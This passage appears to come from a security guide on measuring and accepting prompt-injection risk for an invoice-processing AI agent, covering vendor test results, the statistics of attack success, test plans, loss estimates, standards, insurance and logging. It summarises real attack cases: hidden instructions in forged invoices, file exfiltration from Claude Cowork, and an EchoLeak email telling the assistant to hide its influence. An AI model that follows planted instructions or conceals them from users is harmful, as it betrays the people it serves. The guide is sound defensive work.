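| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, 10 attempts | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

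The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, and those in the browser test are auto mode, which inspects both incoming content and proposed actions. Auto mode is much of the reason the browser test's rate is zero. It cut the rate for Opus 4.8, a far weaker model in this test, from 31.5% to 0.08%. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without equivalent safeguards should use the 3.70% rate as its starting estimate.

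The attackers weren't equally adaptive in all three tests. Shade optimised its computer-use attacks directly against the test cases, but developed its coding attacks on earlier models and reused them on the new ones. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but doesn't say whether the testers could revise their attacks in response to auto mode. A public bug bounty for Opus 5, which would pay outsiders to attack the model directly, was still in preparation when the card came out.

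Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. These reasons are weaker in accounts payable, where a thief can guess roughly what the agent does and a failed forgery may attract little notice.

A model's rank can also change from one test to the next. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in the browser test without safeguards. Sonnet 5 did worse on the benchmark but had the lowest browser rate of the four Claude models, at 0.93%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against its Sol model and 2.94% against its Luna model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Luna's rate was more than twice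 Sol's.

Until recently, there was little to compare with Anthropic's figures. After Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic's included injection tests for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI's for one and Google's for none.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's internal tests, the rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra's 8.5% should not be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Sol's higher score there suggests that the larger set is harder. The figures for Opus 5 also don't apply to its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, or to Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

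### How 92% and 0% can both be correct

Zhang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of about 92%, while Anthropic reported zero. Both tested agents that use websites with a defence running, but almost everything else about the two tests differed.

| | AdaptiveVPI | Opus 5 browser test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A small language model that knows the defence and revises each page for up to ten rounds | Professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario |
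| Agent | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Opus 5, running in the product Claude Cowork |
| Defence | A single detector, action check or prompt change, with results averaged over 10 or 11 of them | Auto mode, which combines probes with an action check |
| Scenario | Pop-ups that look like routine notices and hide a harmful address | 129 selected environments, with attacks in screenshots or page text |

The agent probably explains much of the gap. Without any defence, about nine in ten fixed pop-ups succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5. These figures come from different scenarios, so the exact effect of the model is unknown. Defences also matter, as the results for Opus 4.8 show.

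The 92% doesn't mean that attackers can hijack Opus 5 nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups look like genuine notices, so they might get past both of auto mode's layers despite the zero. Running them against Opus 5 with auto mode on would settle the question. The accounts-payable team should look for a test that matches its own agent's model, its defences and the documents it receives, and will probably have to run one itself.

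### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The earlier estimate for ten hostile invoices a year used a general formula. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, but the card reports 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 38%, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The gap can be even larger with more attempts. On an earlier Gray Swan test, single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the actual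 rate was 63%.

Rounding explains part of the difference for Opus 5. If the true rate per attempt were 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The reported rate is an average over scenarios, each with its own probability pᵢ:

average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

This rate is never higher than the result of putting the average probability into the formula. Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 3.1%, the same as Sol's. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 20% of all scenarios. Extra attempts don't help in the other 78%, and a second success in the same scenario doesn't raise the rate.

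The coding results for Opus 5 fit this explanation. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would break about 27 of them, but the attacker broke only 13.

This should not reassure the accounts-payable team, because it runs one agent, not an average of 28 scenarios. In the invented example, a vulnerable agent would fall to at least one of 15 forged invoices about 90% of the time, while the other kind would resist them all. The published figure of 20% describes neither, and the company can find out which kind it has only by testing its own agent.

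The benchmark also draws on a fixed set of attacks, so the fifteenth attempt uses nothing learned from the first fourteen. A thief who learns from each invoice that fails would succeed more often.

### How much zero successes can show

At 95% confidence, the zero in the browser test is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. That limit comes from setting the chance of no failures in 129 scenarios to 5%:

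(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios within ten attempts, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no failures one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios tested closely approximates the 2.3% figure and is easier to remember than the exact formula.

The number of scenarios is a safer basis for the limit than the number of attempts, because repeated attempts at the same page are not independent trials, as explained above. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total, and using that number would lower the limit to 0.23%.

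| Scenarios tested | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3.6%. The test therefore can't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode. The computer-use test provides even weaker evidence, since one failure in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 30%.

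These limits account only for chance variation and assume that future scenarios resemble those tested. Anthropic selected 129 web environments for its test, so the result gives no upper limit on how often attacks would succeed through scanned invoices or with a different set of tools.

### A test plan for the accounts-payable agent

The team should test a copy of the complete system, with the same model version, prompts, permissions and image-resizing software. The copy uses invented suppliers, contracts and bank accounts, and can't send real mail or move real money.

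The hard limits are the easiest part to test because the test doesn't require a successful injection. A tester takes the model's place and issues forbidden tool calls directly, trying to pay an account that isn't on file, draft forty payments that together exceed the daily cap, open a contract in a session that has read an invoice, and write to an unknown address. The system should block every forbidden call. If one succeeds, the fault is in ordinary code and the team can fix it, so there is no success rate to estimate.

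Other tests cover what an injection could still do within those limits. It could make the model that reads invoices return the wrong supplier, order number or amount, leave out a change of account number, or put a message to the clerk in one of the fields. The injection could arrive in the body of an email, the text stored in a PDF, a scanned image or a supplier's website. These five outcomes and four channels make 20 combinations. With 15 versions of each, varying the supplier, layout and wording, the team has 300 scenarios.

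It should run these scenarios three ways before drawing any conclusion:

- without attacks, to count errors and false alarms on honest invoices;
- with attacks but without detectors and action checks, to confirm that the attacks can work at all;
- with attacks and every defence on.

Ordinary code can compare the returned fields with the correct ones. An attack counts as successful only if the result is the one the attacker wanted, because the model sometimes misreads invoices that contain no attack. If the team has to use a language model as a judge, a person should check its verdicts. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

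If no attack succeeded in the 300 scenarios, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1% for these fixed attacks. The true limit would be somewhat higher, because 15 versions of one idea are less informative than 15 unrelated attacks.

The adaptive test is slower, so the team might begin with one scenario from each of the 20 combinations and allow an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. The attacker should know how the defences work and see their responses. Human testers then try the same scenarios, starting with the defences' designers, who Nasr and colleagues say are often best placed to find the weaknesses. Even if nobody succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14% because there are only 20 scenarios, so the adaptive test is mainly useful for finding weaknesses to fix.

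An attack tuned to one invoice may not work on another. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes scoring finished attacks on a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. The team can do the same by testing each successful injection on new invoices and suppliers. It should also run each one at least ten times, because many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them unchanged on the same model.

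The report to the risk owner should keep the results separate. An invented example might read: "With all defences on, attacks succeeded in 2 of 300 fixed scenarios, for an upper limit of 2.1%. Adaptive attackers who knew the defences succeeded in 4 of 20 scenarios within 200 attempts, all through scanned images. The system wrongly stopped 6 of 300 honest invoices." A single average would hide the problem with scans, which the company could address by sending scanned invoices to a clerk. The report should also state the model version and test date. The risk owner can then work out what the failures might cost.

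The security team should repeat the fixed test whenever it changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the resizing software. A new model also needs a new adaptive test, because attacks tuned to the old model may miss the new one's weaknesses. The team should add new attacks to the fixed set regularly. Google, for example, catalogues new attacks on its Workspace products from internal and external programmes and employs specialist teams to simulate attackers. Once a security team has used an attack to adjust a detector or a prompt, retesting with that attack shows only whether the adjustment still works, so the next measurement needs attacks that nobody has used for tuning.

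## Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

After the tests, the risk owner has to decide whether the company can live with what an attacker could still do.

### From worst outcome to decision

The risk owner and the security team can work through six steps:

1. State the worst outcome for each tool if an attacker controls it.
2. Estimate how many attack campaigns the company will face in a year.
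3. Choose a success rate per campaign and an upper limit on that rate.
4. Calculate the expected loss per year and the largest possible loss.
5. Compare both with the company's risk appetite.
6. Accept the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it to someone else, or refuse the deployment.

The first step ignores how well the model resists attack. For the accounts-payable agent, the answers might be as follows.

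| Tool | Worst outcome without hard limits | Worst outcome with them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment drafting | Up to £2 million goes to thieves before a supplier complains | A smaller sum, set by a cap, and only if a clerk changes a supplier's record |
| Contract search | Competitors obtain every contract | None through the agent, if no model that has read an invoice can open a contract |
| Outgoing mail | Suppliers receive false bank details from the company's own address | A supplier receives the wrong standard letter |
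| Browser for supplier portals | An attacker uses the company's account on every portal, then moves on to other systems | An attacker uses the company's account on every portal |

The last column is reliable only if the limits hold. VentureBeat describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, in which a planted file made the agent send out a user's confidential files. The data left through the address of Anthropic's own API, which the sandbox allowed. The team should therefore try to break each limit before filling in the last column.

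In the second step, a campaign is one attacker's whole effort against the company, however many invoices it involves. Counting campaigns avoids treating an attacker's tenth revised invoice as an unrelated attempt. The company can start with the number of forged invoices its finance department already receives, and correct this estimate once monitoring gives a better one.

The success rate must also cover a whole campaign of repeated attempts, so a published rate for single attempts is too low. It should come from an agent that works the same way as the company's own. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. A company that took its estimate from the coding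 test would have badly underestimated the risk for an agent that clicks through supplier portals.

A company's own payment records are a better guide to the size of a potential loss than surveys are. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) cites an EY survey in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. But "AI failures" covers far more than injection, and the figure doesn't show how much one forged invoice could cost.

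### The accounts-payable estimate

The figures in this example are invented. The company expects ten campaigns a year. The agent can pay only accounts on file, so a thief has to get a false account number into a supplier's record. For example, a false summary might persuade a clerk to skip the phone call. The thief then collects that supplier's payments until the supplier complains, which might take a month and cost £2 million. To limit this loss, the payment system sends no more than £50,000 to a newly changed account in its first month.

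If n is the number of campaigns a year, p the success rate per campaign and L the loss from each success, then

expected loss per year = n × p × L.

The hardest number to choose is p. In the invented test report, attacks succeeded in 2 of 300 fixed scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.1%, and in 4 of 20 adaptive scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 40% by the same method. The table also includes 50%, in case real attackers are better than the testers.

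| Success rate per campaign | Expected yearly loss with the £50,000 cap | Expected yearly loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the upper limit for fixed attacks | £10,000 | £400,000 |
| 20%, as observed for adaptive attacks | £100,000 | £4 million |
| 40%, the upper limit for adaptive attacks | £200,000 | £8 million |
| 50%, to allow for better attackers | £250,000 | £10 million |
| 100% | £500,000 | £20 million |

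These are pessimistic estimates, because they assume that every success takes the full amount and that no clerk makes the phone call.

The cap matters most when the team is unsure of the success rate. An increase in that rate from 2% to 50% adds £240,000 to the expected loss with the cap and £9.6 million without it. Even if every one of ten campaigns succeeded, the cap would limit the total loss to £500,000. The team can also test the cap directly by trying to exceed it, but testing can't reveal the exact success rate of next year's attackers.

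The formula also works backwards. If the company will accept an expected loss of A per year, the highest tolerable success rate is

p = A / (n × L).

The company was willing to lose £20,000 a year to misdirected payments. With the cap, it can tolerate an attack success rate of 4%. If the team ran about 75 adaptive scenarios without a single failure, it could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. Without the cap, the tolerable rate is 0.1%, and the team would need about 3,000 such scenarios, which is more than most companies could run.

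This company can't yet accept the risk. The fixed test suggests a loss of £10,000, which is within its risk appetite, but the adaptive test can't rule out £200,000. All four successful adaptive attacks used scanned images, so the company decides to send scanned invoices to a clerk. No attack succeeded in the remaining 15 of the 20 scenarios, which lowers the upper limit on the attack success rate to 18%. The expected loss is then up to £90,000, which is still too high. Lowering the cap from £50,000 to £10,000 reduces it to £18,000.

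The lower cap adds little work, since it applies only to newly changed accounts and few suppliers change banks in any month. When a larger payment to one of these accounts is due, a second clerk phones the supplier before releasing it. Sending scans to a clerk adds more work, because many suppliers send them.

### Losses that an average hides

Without the cap, and with a success rate of 2%, the expected loss was £400,000 a year. But about 82% of years would cost nothing, and the rest would cost at least £2 million. Over five years, the chance of at least one such loss is 64%. If the company has reserves of £1.5 million, the first successful attack could bankrupt it, so the average over many years would be irrelevant.

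Two risks with the same average loss can therefore call for different decisions. A 1-in-200 chance each year of losing £2 million averages £10,000 a year, the same as the capped risk at 2%. A company could absorb a £50,000 loss from ordinary income but might not survive the £2 million one.

Risk appetite should therefore include a maximum loss as well as an average. This company might add that it must never lose more than £100,000 in a year. With a cap of £10,000 per changed account, ten campaigns that each change one account can't exceed that limit, but an eleventh could. To make the limit hold for any number of campaigns, the company would need a yearly cap on total payments to newly changed accounts, which a person could lift only after checking the accounts.

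Campaigns also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the team puts the success rate at 50% because it doesn't know whether the agent has a certain weakness. If the agent has it, all ten campaigns may succeed, and if it doesn't, none will. With the £50,000 cap, the average loss is still £250,000, but the company will lose either nothing or £500,000. If each campaign succeeded or failed independently, all ten would succeed only about once in a thousand years.

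The company accepts no contract leaks, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. Multiplying a small probability by an invented price would only hide the problem. The team has to show that hard limits close every route by which a contract could leak. If it can't, the risk owner should reject that version of the agent.

### The case for refusal

David C doubts that language models suit systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, and he points to the history of SQL injection. Databases became a core part of many websites before most developers had protected them, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

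David C's argument supports waiting, since a later adopter would benefit from other companies' mistakes. It gives less support to waiting for a complete fix, because he doubts there will ever be one. A company that refuses every agent until someone solves the problem may never use one.

Refusal makes most sense when one successful attack would be intolerable and no hard limit can prevent it. For example, if an agent reads anonymous tips and can look up the identities of whistleblowers, a single leak could put someone in danger. The company could still use a model that sorts the tips without access to the identities. Refusing one tool or one kind of input is often enough, as it was for the scanned invoices.

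Refusing to deploy an agent also has a cost. Suppose the accounts-payable agent would save £60,000 a year in clerks' time, and that testing, monitoring and extra phone calls would cost £25,000. Clerks already lose £15,000 a year to forged invoices, so the agent's expected loss of £18,000 would add only £3,000. The agent would leave the company £32,000 a year better off. Without any cap, the same agent would cost far more than it saved, even if only 2% of attacks succeeded.

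A company can't assume that people are safer than the agent. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, only 13.6% of testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. With management's permission, the team could mix the test invoices into a clerk's ordinary work and count how many get through. For a fair comparison, the clerk should have the same supplier records and the same rule about phoning as the agent. Even if the error rates are equal, the agent may be more dangerous, because a forgery that fools it once can keep fooling it.

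If a company refuses an agent, employees may also find their own tools. According to an AIUC-1 Consortium briefing reported by Help Net Security, 63% of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts, and breaches involving such unauthorised tools cost an average of $670,000 more than standard incidents. The consortium promotes a security standard for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents need one. The figures also don't show that banning an approved tool causes people to use unapproved ones. Still, a company that refuses an agent should check how employees do the work afterwards.

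### Published decisions about browser agents

The clearest public examples concern agents in web browsers. In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons included indirect prompt injection, passwords entered on phishing sites, mistaken purchases and company data sent to outside AI services. Gartner thought companies with low risk tolerance might need to keep the block longer, since some risks would remain.

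This was advice from analysts, so it doesn't show how many companies followed it. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser instead. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology was already widespread in companies. That spread is a reason to doubt that a ban will be complete, but it doesn't make an AI browser safe for the person who approves payments. Blocking AI browsers on a few finance department computers is also much easier than policing a whole company.

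Anthropic accepted risk in stages with its Chrome extension. In August 2025, it limited a pilot to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. It said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and would expand access as its safety measures and confidence improved. During the pilot, it blocked the extension from financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

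Anthropic has since relaxed part of this policy. *Using Claude in Chrome safely* still lists sites with adult or pirated content as blocked, but Claude may now visit financial sites if the user gives permission. Anthropic warns there that the chance of a successful attack remains "non-zero". Because the user now decides whether to allow financial sites, anyone who approves requests without reading them has less protection than before. A company that pays bills through a bank's website could keep the original block in its own network settings.

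The accounts-payable team could also start small, with perhaps 20 suppliers and a low cap. VentureBeat suggests comparing a vendor's security claims with independent test results for 30 days before giving an agent more to do. A month of live use without a successful attack would be much weaker evidence. At ten campaigns a year, the company would expect fewer than one in 30 days, so there may simply have been no attempts.

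### Who signs, and what the record contains

The person who signs to accept a risk must have authority over whatever the agent could lose. If the finance director can approve spending of up to £500,000 and the worst outcome is a loss of £2 million, the decision belongs to the board. With the lower caps, the finance director can accept the payment risk but has no authority over the contracts, so the head of legal would have to accept any risk to them. The head of security signs only to confirm that the evidence is accurate. A project manager whose bonus depends on the launch shouldn't sign for any of these risks.

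The record should let someone who wasn't present reconstruct the decision. For this agent, it might contain these entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, prompts, tools, permissions and image-resizing software on the test date |
| Worst outcomes | The table of tools, with the evidence that each hard limit works |
| Test results | 2 successes in 300 fixed scenarios; 4 in 20 adaptive scenarios, all through scans; none in the other 15 |
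| Estimate | Ten campaigns a year, a success rate of up to 18% and £10,000 per success, for up to £18,000 a year |
| Appetite | £20,000 a year on average, £100,000 in any one year, and no leaked contracts |
| Decision | Accepted for invoices that arrive as text; scans go to a clerk |
| Conditions | A cap of £10,000 on payments to each newly changed account in its first month, and a yearly cap of £100,000 on all such payments |
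| Objections | Any disagreement, with the name of the person who raised it |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |

If nobody renews the record by its expiry date, the agent should lose its payment tool automatically. Otherwise, a temporary acceptance becomes permanent because nobody has time to review it. Setting the expiry at six months is a matter of judgement, but a year seems too long because test results can change greatly between model releases, as they did between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July.

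Some changes should reopen the decision before it expires. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires a new threat review whenever someone adds or updates a setting. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. For the accounts-payable agent, the company should also reopen the decision when the agent gets a new tool, a higher cap or a new kind of document, or when an attack succeeds against a similar product. It should do the same when volume grows, because if the number of suppliers doubles, the number of campaigns may rise too, even if the software hasn't changed.

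The record can also state which facts the conclusion depends on. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic did this for a different risk, that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company from within. Anthropic listed conditions that would invalidate its reassuring conclusion, such as fewer than 25 technical staff having meaningful visibility into the model's behaviour. VentureBeat recommends asking every vendor of agents for a similar list. In accounts payable, the £18,000 estimate might depend on clerks still phoning suppliers about changed accounts. If an audit finds that they have stopped, the estimate no longer applies.

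### What standards and guidance require

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, first published these requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. The standard isn't law, but customers can write it into contracts. The British government plans to align its voluntary code of practice on AI security with the standard, according to Wired-Gov.

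The standard warns that AI systems keep "a higher level of risk" even after an organisation applies controls. It requires organisations that run these systems to choose controls in line with their risk tolerance, taking cost into account, but it sets no acceptable success rate for attacks. It assigns these duties to organisations, so each company has to decide who signs off on the remaining risk.

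Several of its other requirements bear directly on the accounts-payable agent:

- Developers must tell the organisations that run their systems about any threat they can't resolve, and those organisations must tell their users. The clerks should therefore know that a summary of an invoice may be false.
- Developers must manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, such as a multimodal model in a system that uses only one kind of input. If scans go to a clerk, the company should switch off image input altogether.
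- Where human oversight is meant to control a risk, the organisation must build technical measures that support it and verify that they work. An approval screen that clerks click through wouldn't meet this requirement.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far offered less guidance on agents. Its general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. Help Net Security notes that this framework and the international standard ISO 42001 cover matters such as risk committees and documentation. They don't specify the technical controls that agents need, such as checking the details of tool calls or logging injection attempts. Nobody can yet show how much either broad or technically specific frameworks reduce losses. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no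 large long-term studies have compared incident rates under the two kinds.

NIST is working on more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but still as proposed use cases. The only outline available there, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, without adding controls, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

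OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. Security teams can use the list to check whether they have overlooked a known weakness. It has no legal force and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The risk owner still has to decide that level, even if a vendor claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10".

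### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates residual risk only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers of these systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to add controls for those they can't eliminate. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Commission's original proposal called for reducing risks as far as possible, which would have left less room for judgement.

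Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, but it doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice for any company, because a team that has just measured a 4% attack success rate may be tempted to call it acceptable. Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a £50,000 theft from a company wouldn't count by itself.

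Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. The attacks it mentions include inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't mention prompt injection by name or set a maximum success rate for attacks. Good results on invoices that contain no attack wouldn't be enough to show compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model can give the expected output on ordinary test data and a different one when someone alters the input.

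These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards are also unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists draft standards on AI risk management and cybersecurity that were open for public comment until 30 July 2026. Once the standards are published, the Commission still has to harmonise them before companies can use them to demonstrate compliance.

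The accounts-payable agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III is an exhaustive list, according to CDBF's *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law. The nearest entry, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Matching invoices to orders involves neither evaluating creditworthiness nor detecting fraud. But if the company later used the agent to decide which self-employed suppliers could have an advance, the agent might be assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The company would need legal advice before making that change, and it could have the duties of a provider because it built the agent itself.

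### What contracts and insurance leave with the company

A company transfers a risk by paying someone else to bear part of the loss, but it can rarely transfer the whole loss. If the accounts-payable agent sends a supplier's money to a thief, the company usually still owes the supplier, so it pays twice unless it can recover the first payment.

The company could try to claim compensation from the model provider or the vendor of a security product. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to one year's fees. If the company pays £30,000 a year, it could then recover at most £30,000 of a £2 million loss, and only by showing that the vendor broke the contract. One successful injection may not prove a breach, particularly when the vendor has warned, as Anthropic does, that attacks can succeed. The company should therefore negotiate promises it can check, such as prompt notice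 of new attacks, a deadline for fixes and help after an incident.

Proving what happened may also be difficult. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a survey by the security company Arkose Labs in which only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could prove an AI agent had caused an incident. Arkose sells products in this area, and the survey measured confidence rather than ability. Still, a company will struggle to persuade a vendor or an insurer if it hasn't kept the invoice as the model received it, along with the tool calls and the clerk's approval.

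Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the policy's wording. A crime policy may cover losses when a thief deceives an employee, but it may be unclear whether it covers them when a thief deceives a model. A cyber policy may require a break-in, whereas an injected invoice arrives through the ordinary mailbox. Some policies set a lower limit for payment fraud than for other losses, or cover it only if staff phoned the supplier before paying. Before launching the agent, the company should describe the forged £8,400 invoice to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would cover the loss.

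Suppose a policy pays up to £500,000 for each loss, after the company has paid the first £25,000. If the agent has no cap and loses £2 million, the insurer pays £500,000 and the company bears £1.5 million, which would use up all its reserves. With the £10,000 cap, every loss is below £25,000, so the insurer pays nothing. The policy would help most if the cap failed and the company lost a few hundred thousand pounds. It might also pay for lawyers after a contract leaked, but the competitor would still know the company's prices.

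## Monitoring and responding after deployment

The finance director accepted the payment risk assuming that the company would face ten attack campaigns a year and that clerks would keep phoning suppliers. Once the agent is in use, the team can check both assumptions. With the right records, the team can also catch some attackers while their attempts are still failing.

### What to record

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's full input and output and every tool call. For the accounts-payable agent, the log might look like this.

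| Record | What it contains | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text the model received, and the resized image if the agent accepts scans | Whether an instruction reached the model |
| Source | The sender, file or web address behind each item, with the time | Who could have written it, and which other sessions read it |
| Output | Everything the model wrote, including answers that the software rejected | What the model did with the instruction |
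| Tool calls | The tool, the details and the result, including failed and blocked calls | What changed outside the model |
| Checks | Detector scores, action-check verdicts and the approval screen the clerk saw | Which defence failed |
| Versions | The model, prompts, permissions and conversion software in use | How to reproduce the attack |

The original invoice is no substitute for the first row, because the company may have replaced its conversion software by the time anyone investigates.

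Ordinary software has to write the log, because a hijacked agent's report of its own work is unreliable. In EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider's email told the assistant not to mention the email. The answer gave the user no hint that the email had influenced it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) links this concealment to weak logging and to the NIST controls for audit records. The agent's user account should also have no permission to edit or delete the log.

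Storage costs little for text and much more for screenshots. If the company later let the agent read scans, 50,000 three-page invoices a year would take up 60 GB at 0.4 MB a page. A browser agent that saved a 1 MB screenshot at each of 50 steps, for 1,000 tasks a day, would produce about 18,000 GB a year.

Privacy is the harder problem. The log contains bank details, the home addresses of self-employed suppliers and anything else people put in their emails, so a thief might want it as much as the contracts. Only a few investigators should have access, and the software should remove passwords before it saves anything. Data protection law in the UK and the EU also requires the company to justify how long it keeps personal data. Two weeks would be too short, because a supplier may take a month to notice a missing payment. The company might keep full inputs for 90 days, and tool calls and sources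 for a year.

The log also contains untrusted content, so if the team asks a language model to summarise it, a stored injection can hijack that model too. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes many real injections and opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow them. A model that reads the log should have no tools.

### Signs that someone is refining an attack

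David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. A test by the security company Salt Labs followed this pattern, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The company targeted Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Manus flagged the first hidden instruction as malicious and warned its user. The researchers then tried other ways of encoding instructions until one made Manus run their code on its server. Manus warned the user again, but only after the code had run. A user who acted on the first warning would have had time to disconnect the mailbox.

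The accounts-payable team can look for similar early signs.

| Signal | How an attack could cause it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks a tool call | A hijacked model tries to do something outside its permissions | An update has broken a permission |
| An action check rejects a call as unrelated to the task | The model is following an outsider's request | The clerk's request was vague |
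| A field contains the wrong kind of answer, such as a sentence where the amount should be | The injection is trying to get a message to the clerk | The invoice has an unusual layout |
| The extracted text contains words that don't appear on the page | Someone has hidden an instruction in the file | Accounting software left notes in the file |
| Nearly identical invoices arrive with small changes in wording | The attacker is revising a failed attempt | A supplier is correcting a mistake |

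Each of these weak signals will also occur without an attack, but the team can learn more by linking them. One blocked call is probably a fault, but three in a week, all following invoices that name the same new bank account, are probably part of one campaign. The software should group alarms by sender, bank account and wording.

A decoy gives a much clearer signal because no legitimate job needs it. The team can put a contract with an invented supplier in the document store and raise an alarm whenever the agent tries to open it.

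Attackers also watch the company's replies. If it sends one reply when it rejects an invoice and another when it queries a bank account, they can tell how far each forgery got. Sending the same acknowledgement in every case reveals less to them.

### What early detection is worth

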